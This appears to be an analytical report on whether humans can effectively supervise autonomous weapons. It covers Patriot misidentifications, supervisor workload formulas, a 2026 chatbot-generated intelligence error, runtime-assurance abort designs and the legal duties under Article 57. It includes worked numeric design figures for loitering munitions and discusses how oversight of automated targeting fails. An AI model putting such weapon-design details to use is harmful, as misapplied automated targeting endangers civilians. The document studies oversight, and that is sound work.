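The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming towards the crew. The software had classified the Tornado as one from the way it was flying. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much closer to the threat Iraq actually posed.

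The crew had one main check, an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had failed without any warning to the pilots. The battery also lacked one of the sets of codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore couldn't compare the symbol on their screen with the fuller picture of the airspace that other units had.

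According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives only ten seconds from detection to impact, but the board's figure deserves more weight because the board investigated the accident. One minute is also three times the longest total in the illustrative time condition. The crew had time to think, but almost no independent information to consider. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

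On 2 April, despite the army's new standby rule, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a report published in 2005. It criticised the poor results of the electronic identification system and the lack of links between units. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, didn't suit a war in which friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more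 control, which required new software, displays and training.

All this happened without machine learning. A learned recogniser would make the crew's task even harder, because nobody could read its criteria in advance and see that they were too broad.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Robot researchers estimate a supervisor's capacity from two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it before leaving it alone again. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine them as follows:

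number of machines = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can search by itself for 60 seconds and each check takes 15 seconds, the supervisor can check four other drones before returning to it, which makes five in all. The formula assumes that they move from one drone to the next without any delay. Mary Cummings, an American researcher and former Navy pilot, and her colleagues therefore added waiting time, WT. This includes the time a drone waits because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs attention:

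number of machines = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If a lapse of attention adds 15 seconds of waiting, the supervisor can handle 60 / 30 + 1 = 3 drones, two fewer than without the lapse. A lapse that short would not matter to someone supervising a single drone.

Both formulas describe a steady round of checks, but attacks come at irregular times. Once a weapon starts its final approach, it may need continuous attention. Its neglect time is then zero, and the formula gives one machine per person. Suppose each of a supervisor's drones makes one 20-second approach at a random time in a ten-minute period. With five drones, a given approach has about a 24% chance of overlapping with another. With 20 drones, the chance is over 70%. A commander could avoid overlaps by letting only one drone attack at a time, but would lose much of the advantage of having 20.

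*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) describes an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel each monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. Those with 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. The results suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. Participants planned routes and assigned targets that somebody else had identified, so the study doesn't show that anyone can check 12 target identifications at once.

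People have supervised many more machines in swarm trials. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 drones and ground robots in a city. In its last field experiment, at Fort Campbell in 2021, a single commander directed more than 100 machines. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. They found that it often passed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

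If one person supervised 100 machines one by one, spending 15 seconds on each, every machine would have to run alone for almost 25 minutes. The OFFSET commander instead chose a tactic, such as surrounding or searching a building, and the software picked the vehicles, planned their routes and kept them apart. If the 100 machines had formed five groups of 20, the commander would have had five groups to supervise, which is the number the simple formula gives.

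The OFFSET robots carried no weapons, and the objects they looked for had printed markers that a computer can read easily, so the commander didn't have to judge whether the software had confused a bus with a launcher. The trial is good evidence that one person can direct the movements of a large swarm, but it provides almost no evidence about whether that person can check what each robot is about to attack.

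The two operators of Ukraine's planned ALITA system could each plausibly send out 32 interceptors if the software handled the flying, but they might not have time to reconsider each target.

### The report about a Chinese ship

People can miss a machine's mistake even when they have far more time than a weapon crew. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported such a case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

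An analyst at a special operations command had entered information about the cargo into a chatbot, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, and sent out the report. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely, found the mistake and called the operation off.

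CNN's account rests on anonymous sources. According to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026), four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, two of those four said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and a further source said military aircraft were in the air. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command did not immediately respond either. The other news reports repeat CNN's. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two members of Congress later mentioned the incident in a letter to President Trump, but they gave no sign of having separate evidence.

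The core of the story is probably true, since several people described the same sequence of events, but the details are less certain. One source called the report "entirely false", yet CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

The chatbot supported a decision and didn't control a weapon, so we can learn little from the case about supervision during an attack. It does show how a machine's error can pass through several people. The analyst should have compared the chatbot's answer with the cargo documents. The people who received the report saw a familiar format that they normally trusted, and apparently didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the key identification. Each reader may have assumed that someone before them had checked it. According to Ynetnews, officials told CNN that the US military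 has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

A human check eventually stopped the operation because officials had time and could go back to the original material. A drone supervisor with nine seconds and a video feed can't do that kind of check.

Newer command software may make such checks harder. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine systems that choose their own sources, use other software and pass tasks to one another. These handoffs speed up activity and leave people less time between a failure and its consequences. They warn that an operator's presence alone doesn't amount to oversight.

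### Breaks, training, displays and alarms

Supporters of human supervision can reply that most of these failures involved badly designed jobs. Better training, clearer screens and alarms at risky moments might restore the supervisor's attention when it is needed. Experiments partly support this, though the size of the benefit varies.

Breaks have some of the clearest effects on attention. Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth found a half-hour break or a telephone call could reduce or even eliminate the decline in attention, whereas urging people to concentrate had no effect. In another experiment they describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed targets and slow reactions. An armed force could easily provide such breaks by rotating its supervisors, as long as each replacement has time to understand the situation before taking over.

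Telling people how well they were doing also helped in Mackworth's experiments. Feedback doesn't always help, as *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* reports. It also requires knowing the right answers, which a weapon crew rarely does during a mission. Trainers can get around this by planting false targets whose identity they know, much as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. Planted errors would also make errors more common, which should help supervisors keep looking. But the software must never let a planted target reach a live weapon, and a supervisor who suspects that an error is a test might react less urgently to a real one.

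Training works better when people experience the machine's failures than when they only hear about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 24 people who diagnosed faults in a simulated plant with an automated adviser. Those who had received some wrong advice during training checked more of the relevant information afterwards. They still didn't check everything they needed to, and the researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency but doesn't completely prevent it.

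John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, considers training essential. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also doubts that people are well suited to monitoring a system for long periods and then intervening suddenly, so more hours of the same drills would not be enough. For a learned component, instructors would need examples of the mistakes that the current version makes. If the supplier replaces the model every few days, last month's examples may be misleading.

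Displays can help if they show the supervisor when to doubt the machine. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots using an automated adviser in simulated icy conditions. Pilots who saw a continually updated estimate of the adviser's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a decision when the advice was wrong.

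That benefit depends on the confidence estimate falling when the adviser is likely to be wrong. If a recogniser is less accurate in a new theatre but still reports 0.95, the estimate would discourage its supervisor from looking again. A more useful screen might show facts that don't depend on the recogniser, such as a recent picture from another drone, the locations of known hospitals and the vehicle's route over the past ten minutes. No public experiment appears to have measured how many targeting errors such a screen would prevent.

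Alarms help supervisors only if they are accurate enough. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon compared 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with a warning aid than without one when the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested together were right about 58% of the time, counting both the errors they caught and the correct pictures they accepted. This figure is only roughly comparable to the 70% threshold, because overall accuracy also depends on how rare errors are. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 80% of the time on the same pictures while catching no errors.

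Software could also monitor the supervisor's attention. Ficarella and colleagues found in a laboratory that certain eye movements predicted slow reactions better than chance, so a console might detect when the supervisor's attention drifts and sound a tone before a drone selects its target. However, better than chance is a low standard, and a mistimed tone would distract the supervisor. Even after a well-timed tone, the supervisor would still have to work out the situation from the beginning.

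Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors. A supervisor who objects too readily blocks valid attacks, just as an oversensitive monitor does. Such a mistake may be acceptable for a strike near a village but not for defence against incoming missiles, so trainers have to measure how often supervisors block valid attacks as well as how often they allow attacks they should have stopped.

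Armed forces could test the supervisors and the weapon together in an exercise with ordinary crews at the end of a normal shift. Trainers could plant 100 wrong targets among 10,000 proposals and count how many the supervisors stop. If they stopped 60, their true success rate would probably lie between about 50% and 70%. Richard and colleagues leave this question for later research because it needs experiments with human participants, and they add that operators can learn how far to rely on a system only if its own performance has a known baseline. No armed force seems to have published such a test for a weapon with a learned recogniser, so claims that a supervisor will catch its mistakes rest mostly on evidence from other jobs.

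## Stopping an attack or falling back to safer behaviour

When a supervisor or runtime monitor catches a mistake in time, the weapon still needs something safer to do than hit its target. It might break off the attack, divert to an empty area, destroy itself, fly home, or hold off until a person approves the target again. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 study by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that some existing weapons deactivate themselves, cancel their mission or self-destruct in situations their programming doesn't allow.

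### What an alarm can trigger

Weapon makers don't appear to publish the point at which each response stops working, so the figures below are for an imaginary 10-kilogram loitering munition that cruises at 25 metres per second and attacks at 60.

| Response | When it stops working | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Abort: break off and circle again | About 140 metres from the target, 2.4 seconds before impact | The munition may hit something beyond the target |
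| Divert to a place chosen before launch | When the munition can no longer turn towards that place or reach it | People may have moved there since launch |
| Self-destruct in the air | When bystanders are within range of the fragments (0.8 seconds before impact if that range is 50 metres) | Fragments and burning parts fall on people below |
| Return to base | When the battery holds too little energy for the flight home | A live warhead lands near the crew, or the enemy follows the munition to them |
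| Wait for renewed approval | When the link fails, or the munition is too close to break off | A real missile launcher has time to fire |

The figure for an abort comes from the size of the munition's turning circle. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s², about twice the force of gravity, the circle has a radius r = v² / a = 60² / 20 = 180 metres. To pass the target at a distance m, it has to start turning at a distance D:

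D = √((r + m)² − r²)

With m = 50 metres, D is 143 metres. Switching off the warhead can work later than this because the munition doesn't have to turn. But the munition would still hit with about as much energy as a one-tonne car at 22 km/h and might leave unexploded explosive on the ground.

The wind affects how late the munition can turn back. From 15 km away, the return flight takes 10 minutes in still air and nearly 17 minutes against a headwind of 10 metres per second. With 12 minutes of battery left, the munition would make it back in still air but come down about 4 km short against that headwind.

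### If the link fails

Designers also have to choose in advance what the weapon does when it loses contact. It can carry on unless it receives an order to stop, as drones in Ukraine commonly do when they hold their lock on a target through jamming. Or it can stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, which protects bystanders better but lets the enemy prevent attacks by jamming.

Suppose the supervisor's console sends a permission signal every second, and the weapon aborts if it misses three in a row. If the link loses 10% of the signals at random, about 1.6% of 20-second attacks will abort needlessly. If jamming raises the loss to 70%, about 98% will abort. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so even without jamming, more than 1.6% of attacks would probably abort needlessly.

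A commander might accept that a lost link stops an attack on a parked truck in a village, but would be unlikely to accept that it stops an interceptor protecting a hospital from incoming drones. The designers could also change the rule during the mission, so that a lost link stops the weapon while it is searching but not after a person has approved a particular target. If the link were lost after the approval, nobody could respond to later changes.

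### How runtime assurance works

For some dangers, the weapon can correct itself without a radio link or a human decision. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a design in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a more complicated one is about to break a safety limit. Suppose the munition has to stay inside a boundary on a map. The learned controller proposes a steering command, u_des, which nobody has verified. A monitor predicts where this command would take the munition in the next fraction of a second. A switch then selects the command that actually reaches the control surfaces, u_act. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule, here in simplified form:

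u_act = u_des if the predicted state is in the safe set, and u_b otherwise

The backup command u_b is a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, in this case a hard turn away from the boundary.

The safe set has to be smaller than the permitted area. A munition flying straight at the boundary at 60 metres per second needs 180 metres to turn. If it is 100 metres from the boundary, it is still inside the permitted area, but no command can stop it from leaving. Hobbs and colleagues give the similar example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the munition travels 6 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over at least 186 metres from the boundary. Wind and errors in the measured position require a further margin.

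Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the munition is safe, the munition may head for the boundary again. Engineers can instead keep the backup in control until a person has assessed the problem. For a weapon, this could mean no attack without renewed approval.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers can change the primary controller without repeating the safety verification, and a more complex controller doesn't make the verification harder. This would be a great advantage for a weapon whose supplier replaces its model every few days. The safety guarantee depends on the munition moving as the engineers' equations predict. The extra software can fail or give an attacker another way in, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against using it where a simple controller would be good enough.

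### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-documented example in aviation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots if they fail to control the aircraft safely. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take during a recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the F-16 version rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

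Hobbs and colleagues recount how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor saw this from another aircraft and radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger and sent the right order over a working radio, but the student was unconscious and could not carry it out.

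The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers used the results to decide that Auto GCAS should activate less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still recover, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

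Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. DefenceTalk quotes a figure of 34 F-16 crashes of this kind, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004. The saves are good evidence that the method works in service, although the two fullest counts come from organisations that helped to develop it. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes that still happened. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of such deaths, but this is a claim about its potential.

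### Why "too low" is easier to test than "civilian"

A rule against flying too low suits this method because engineers can write it as a number, such as:

height above the ground − 50 metres ≥ 0

An altimeter measures an aircraft's height, the laws of motion can be used to predict it a second ahead, and pulling up increases it. Nothing comparable exists for civilian status. A pickup truck carrying ammunition in the morning may look the same from the air when it carries a family in the afternoon. SIPRI's 2020 report similarly argues that a target profile based on technical characteristics can't prevent unlawful attacks by itself, because people and objects can quickly gain or lose legal protection.

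A monitor for target identity would therefore need a second recogniser or one of the statistical checks described earlier, which miss many errors and raise many false alarms. The switch to the backup could work perfectly, but nobody would have verified the test that triggers it. Hobbs and colleagues quote an earlier judgment that specification, or stating exactly what a system must do, is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

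Engineers can verify some substitutes for the missing test. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrated on dangers such as collisions, and extends runtime assurance to restricted areas and to whether a vehicle has enough of its budget left to complete its mission. A munition could stay 500 metres away from every hospital on a list and keep enough battery to fly home. The distance limit would protect those hospitals, but not an ambulance a kilometre away from one.

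Even a boundary on a map works only while the weapon's position estimate is accurate. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and the estimate drifts by 1 metre per second, after ten minutes the munition could be 600 metres outside its area without the monitor detecting it. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene when a system it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot in control. A munition without a communications link has no pilot to take over, so the safer response is to stop attacking once its position estimate becomes unreliable.

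### Limits set before launch

People can restrict beforehand what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, even if nobody can watch it live. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment, and control through human–machine interaction during use. Puscas credits this division to a 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC.

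Control over the weapon includes limits on target type, area, duration and number of engagements. Control over the environment means choosing or creating a place without civilians, for example by radioing ships and aircraft to stay away. Human–machine interaction covers watching the weapon and switching it off. Without a data link, operators can do neither after launch, and only the other two kinds of control remain.

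In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory accept that this may sometimes be the only feasible kind of control, for example when communications are jammed, attacks are too fast for people or systems are too numerous to supervise. They write that planners in such cases have to think through the moral, ethical and legal contingencies in advance.

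The limits reduce different risks. A smaller area contains fewer objects that the recogniser could mistake for a target. A shorter duration leaves less time for the situation to change after the crew last checked it. A narrow target type, such as tanks, leaves out objects that civilians also use. A cap on engagements limits the total damage but doesn't make any single attack more likely to be correct.

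### Ten minutes at sea and in a town

Suppose a munition may attack one warship inside a rectangle of 4 by 5 km at sea, and shuts itself down after ten minutes. The crew needs to know how far around the rectangle the sea has to be empty:

empty margin = speed of the fastest civilian vessel × (age of the last check + active time)

A ferry at 20 knots, or about 10 metres per second, covers 6 km in ten minutes. If the crew's radar shows no civilian vessel inside the rectangle or within 6 km of it when the weapon becomes active, no ferry can get in before the weapon shuts down. If the munition takes another ten minutes to arrive after the last check, the margin has to be 12 km. The crew's information will stay valid for as long as the weapon can attack, unless the radar misses a small wooden boat or sailors take to lifeboats during the ten minutes.

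Suppose the crew sends the same weapon, with a recogniser trained on missile launchers, to a town under the same limits. No empty margin is possible because civilians are already inside the rectangle. A car at 50 km/h covers more than 8 km in ten minutes, and a person can step out of a doorway in a second.

Errors also become far more likely in the town than at sea. If the recogniser mistakes one civilian object in 1,000 for its target, two undetected fishing boats would produce an average of 0.002 false targets. If the town has 5,000 vehicles, they would produce an average of five. If one real launcher were also present and the software ranked the six candidates no better than chance, a weapon limited to one engagement would attack the wrong vehicle five times out of six.

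Tighter limits would help. At the same traffic density, a square with sides of 200 metres would contain about ten vehicles and produce 0.01 false targets. If the weapon were active for only 30 seconds, the crew would need to watch for cars on streets within roughly 420 metres until the attack began, and by then they would practically have chosen the target themselves.

### Whether limits can replace live monitoring

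Some specialists would accept a weapon without live monitoring in favourable conditions. In a SIPRI (2024) exercise, participants considered an imaginary munition that would search for enemy tanks for two hours without a communications link, in an area free of civilians. Most tolerated it, mainly because they could presume a tank would remain a lawful target throughout the attack. When the targets were pickup trucks and civilians might be present, everyone wanted much stricter controls, and more than half said nobody should build autonomous weapons to attack such targets. Most participants were lawyers specialising in the law of armed conflict, so their views may not be typical.

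The tank scenario also assumed that no civilians were present. A car at 50 km/h can cover 100 km in two hours, so a real commander would need more than one look at the area. Terrain, a closed front line or a reliable roadblock might provide enough assurance, but an empty road on a drone's camera would not.

The main objection is that civilians can enter the target area after launch. According to SIPRI, critics worry that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon and that its user doesn't know or choose the specific target. The 2020 report concludes that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use. The ICRC (2022) proposes combining limits on targets, duration, area and scale with effective supervision and timely deactivation. Puscas adds that controls let an operator intervene when events invalidate the plan.

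Landmines show that fixed precautions can fail badly. Nobody can supervise a mine, so armies relied on fences and warning signs. SIPRI judges that these measures did not effectively reduce the risk to civilians, and a treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines in 1997. The comparison is weaker for a munition that shuts down after ten minutes, because a mine can remain active for years after its fence has fallen down.

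Supporters of fixed limits can argue that live monitoring often fails too, because supervisors get tired, trust the machine too much and may have only seconds to act. A limit works the same way throughout a shift, so it is worth having even when someone is watching. But it covers only what its planners foresaw. If a school bus stops beside a correctly identified launcher, the attack may be within every limit, and only someone with a live view of the scene and a working way to abort could save the passengers.

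Fixed limits can therefore replace live monitoring only if the facts the crew checked before launch will stay true until the weapon shuts down. The munition at sea can come close to meeting this condition, but the one in the town can't. Many attacks fall between the two, such as one on tanks in open fields near a road. A second drone could watch the road and relay an order to stop if a car appeared, as long as the munition could still receive it.

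## Whether the law requires monitoring during an attack

The law of armed conflict addresses changes during an attack, such as a school bus stopping beside a targeted launcher after the munition has taken off. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they are attacking something other than a military objective, or something with special protection, such as a hospital. They must do the same if they can expect the attack to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

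The protocol binds the states that have joined it, including Austria, Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Türkiye have not joined, so they are bound here only by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. The ICRC's study of customary law contains almost the same rule, except that each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, a qualification the treaty paragraph lacks. Neither version specifies whether anyone has to watch the attack.

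### A duty to react or a duty to watch

On a narrow reading, attackers only have to act on what they happen to learn. The same article requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify their target, but the paragraph on cancelling contains no similar requirement. Military practice also supports this reading, since armies have long fired artillery shells and ballistic missiles that nobody can recall, and states don't treat these weapons as unlawful for that reason alone. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel covers only people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel, which excludes an operator with no radio link.

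A wider reading starts from the first paragraph of Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, concludes that attackers must gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It argues that instructions issued in advance can't be enough alone, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after it has begun. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol gives the example of an airman who is ordered to machine-gun troops on a road but finds only children going to school, and so must not fire. The commentary adds that attackers who can't see their target must be even more careful.

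Legal scholars have argued more about the broader question of whether the law requires human judgement in each attack. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), argue that it doesn't, provided that the people who send an autonomous weapon take feasible precautions. Eric Talbot Jensen defends a similar view in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the law already presupposes human judgement in decisions to kill. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), count being able to intervene in time as part of human control. The first two works fit the narrow reading better and the other two fit the wider one, but all four are mainly about who decides on an attack, which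 a person can do without watching it.

Under the narrow reading, the duty begins only when a mistake becomes apparent, so an attacker who switches off the camera can never breach it. Supporters can reply that the duties of verification and constant care still apply, but those duties raise the same question of how long the attacker has to keep checking.

The comparison with artillery is also weaker than it looks. A shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place that a person chose. A munition that searches for ten minutes picks its target after launch, so nobody has verified that particular object when the attack begins. Past practice with shells therefore supports unmonitored fire at a known target more than it supports letting software find one.

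One of the few official findings on a weapon already in flight concerns a NATO attack in Serbia. On 12 April 1999 an American aircraft fired a camera-guided bomb at the Grdelica railway bridge, and a passenger train came onto the bridge before impact. The crew then fired a second bomb. At least ten people died. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal found that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the crew had not deliberately attacked the train. It estimated that the person controlling the first bomb had less than seven or eight seconds to react, and found too little basis to investigate the first strike. Because the train was already on the bridge when the crew fired the second bomb, the committee's members disagreed about whether that strike was reckless, but they agreed not to recommend investigating it either.

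The committee was deciding whether to investigate possible war crimes, which is a stricter test than whether a state broke Article 57. Still, its reasoning suggests that the law may require little of an operator who has a live picture but only seconds to act. The Hornet's reported lock-on leaves about nine seconds. If the same standard applied, an operator who failed to notice a bus in that time would probably face no charge. A legal duty to watch the final approach would therefore protect few civilians unless the operator also had time to act on what they saw.

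### What "feasible" means

The ICRC defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Whether monitoring is feasible therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the equipment. A radio that can send video may be too dangerous to use if the signal would lead enemy drones to the crew. But if the unit has a spare drone that can safely watch the target from above and relay an abort order, its commander would find it hard to justify not using it.

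Feasibility also depends on what the attacker has available. If a commander has one drone linked by optical fibre and another with no link, Article 57 requires feasible precautions in choosing between them. In the ICRC's view, the commander can't excuse a missing precaution by pointing to the weapon's design if another available weapon would have made the precaution possible. The ICRC says that when a weapon attacks too fast for anyone to intervene, the rules "may require" the user to choose a different one. A commander with two autonomous weapons may therefore have to choose the one that allows rapid intervention if the other doesn't.

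Schmitt and Thurnher reach a similar result by a different argument. They accept that the law can forbid a particular use of an autonomous weapon when another weapon would cause less civilian harm without sacrificing military advantage. The military advantage condition leaves a large exception for jamming. If jamming would stop a drone that relies on a communications link but not one that operates without it, choosing the linked drone would mean giving up the attack, so the law would not require that choice.

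The reported but unconfirmed Ukrainian test of ten autonomous quadcopters shows why it matters how a weapon came to have no communications link. If jamming cut the link, the planners could argue that live supervision wasn't feasible. If they removed it themselves, as the drone developer Kokhanovskyy's account implies, they would need another reason for the lack of supervision, such as the danger of revealing the crew's position.

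Even when the decision to send a weapon that nobody can watch is justified, the ICRC says the user must be satisfied before launch that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, whatever triggers it. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off. The munition limited to ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea might pass this test. The munition in the town example would fail because its software could be expected to mistake five civilian vehicles for launchers.

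If a state buys only weapons that nobody can supervise, its commanders can truthfully say years later that they had no alternative. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to choose weapons carefully, but procurement officials usually do neither. The legal review under Article 36 does apply when a state acquires a new weapon, but reviewers must determine only whether international law would prohibit its use, not whether a weapon that could be better supervised was on sale.

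The ICRC tries to close this gap by saying that designers need to let users monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate an autonomous weapon in time. But it accepts weapons without these functions if they can effectively destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup that deactivates them. So even the strongest advocate of monitoring does not treat every weapon that can't be supervised in flight as unlawful. The best-supported conclusion is that attackers must keep monitoring when they practicably can, and that they can't escape this duty by choosing not to. Current law doesn't clearly stop a state from choosing a weapon that can't be monitored when it has a real military justification for doing so.

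### What the Pentagon requires

US policy requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued this policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It doesn't fix one level for every weapon, so a person may exercise judgement by approving each target or by choosing when and where to activate the system.

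Several requirements relate directly to monitoring. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

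System status may not include a picture of the target, so a screen could meet this requirement without showing that the drone was approaching a bus. If the drone loses its link, it can't receive a deactivation order or ask the operator for more input, so only its own software can enforce the limits on time and area.

The directive defines operator-supervised autonomous weapons as those whose operators can intervene before the weapon does unacceptable damage. It treats these as one type of autonomous weapon, so it clearly also covers weapons whose operators can't intervene in this way. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks don't need this approval, which gives developers a reason to keep a supervisor. Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon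 on an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, for example because of jamming, it must not select targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

These requirements are department policy, which the Pentagon can change without a treaty or a vote in Congress. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the US was pushing for fully autonomous AI-guided weapons. It is unclear whether the January 2023 text had changed by December 2026.

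### The British debate

In 2026, British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor, which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

Semafor doesn't specify which restriction the officials wanted to lift, and it reports no decision. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. This wording doesn't necessarily require a person to select each target, so the officials might be reinterpreting the policy or abandoning part of it.

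Article 57 would still apply after either change, because Britain is a party to the protocol, and monitoring during the attack would become more important. A person who chooses the target has seen it at least once before the weapon strikes, but if the software chooses, the supervisor may not see the target until after it has been selected, with only the flight time left to object.

The official's argument about adversaries is more about military competition than law. An enemy that ignores human control may attack faster, which could make some precautions impracticable for the defenders. But one side's violations don't release the other from its duties towards civilians.

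### The UN text of December 2025

States have discussed new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements for a possible instrument. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contained the wording it had provisionally agreed on.

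Three of its clauses deal with control after launch. States should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including through limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

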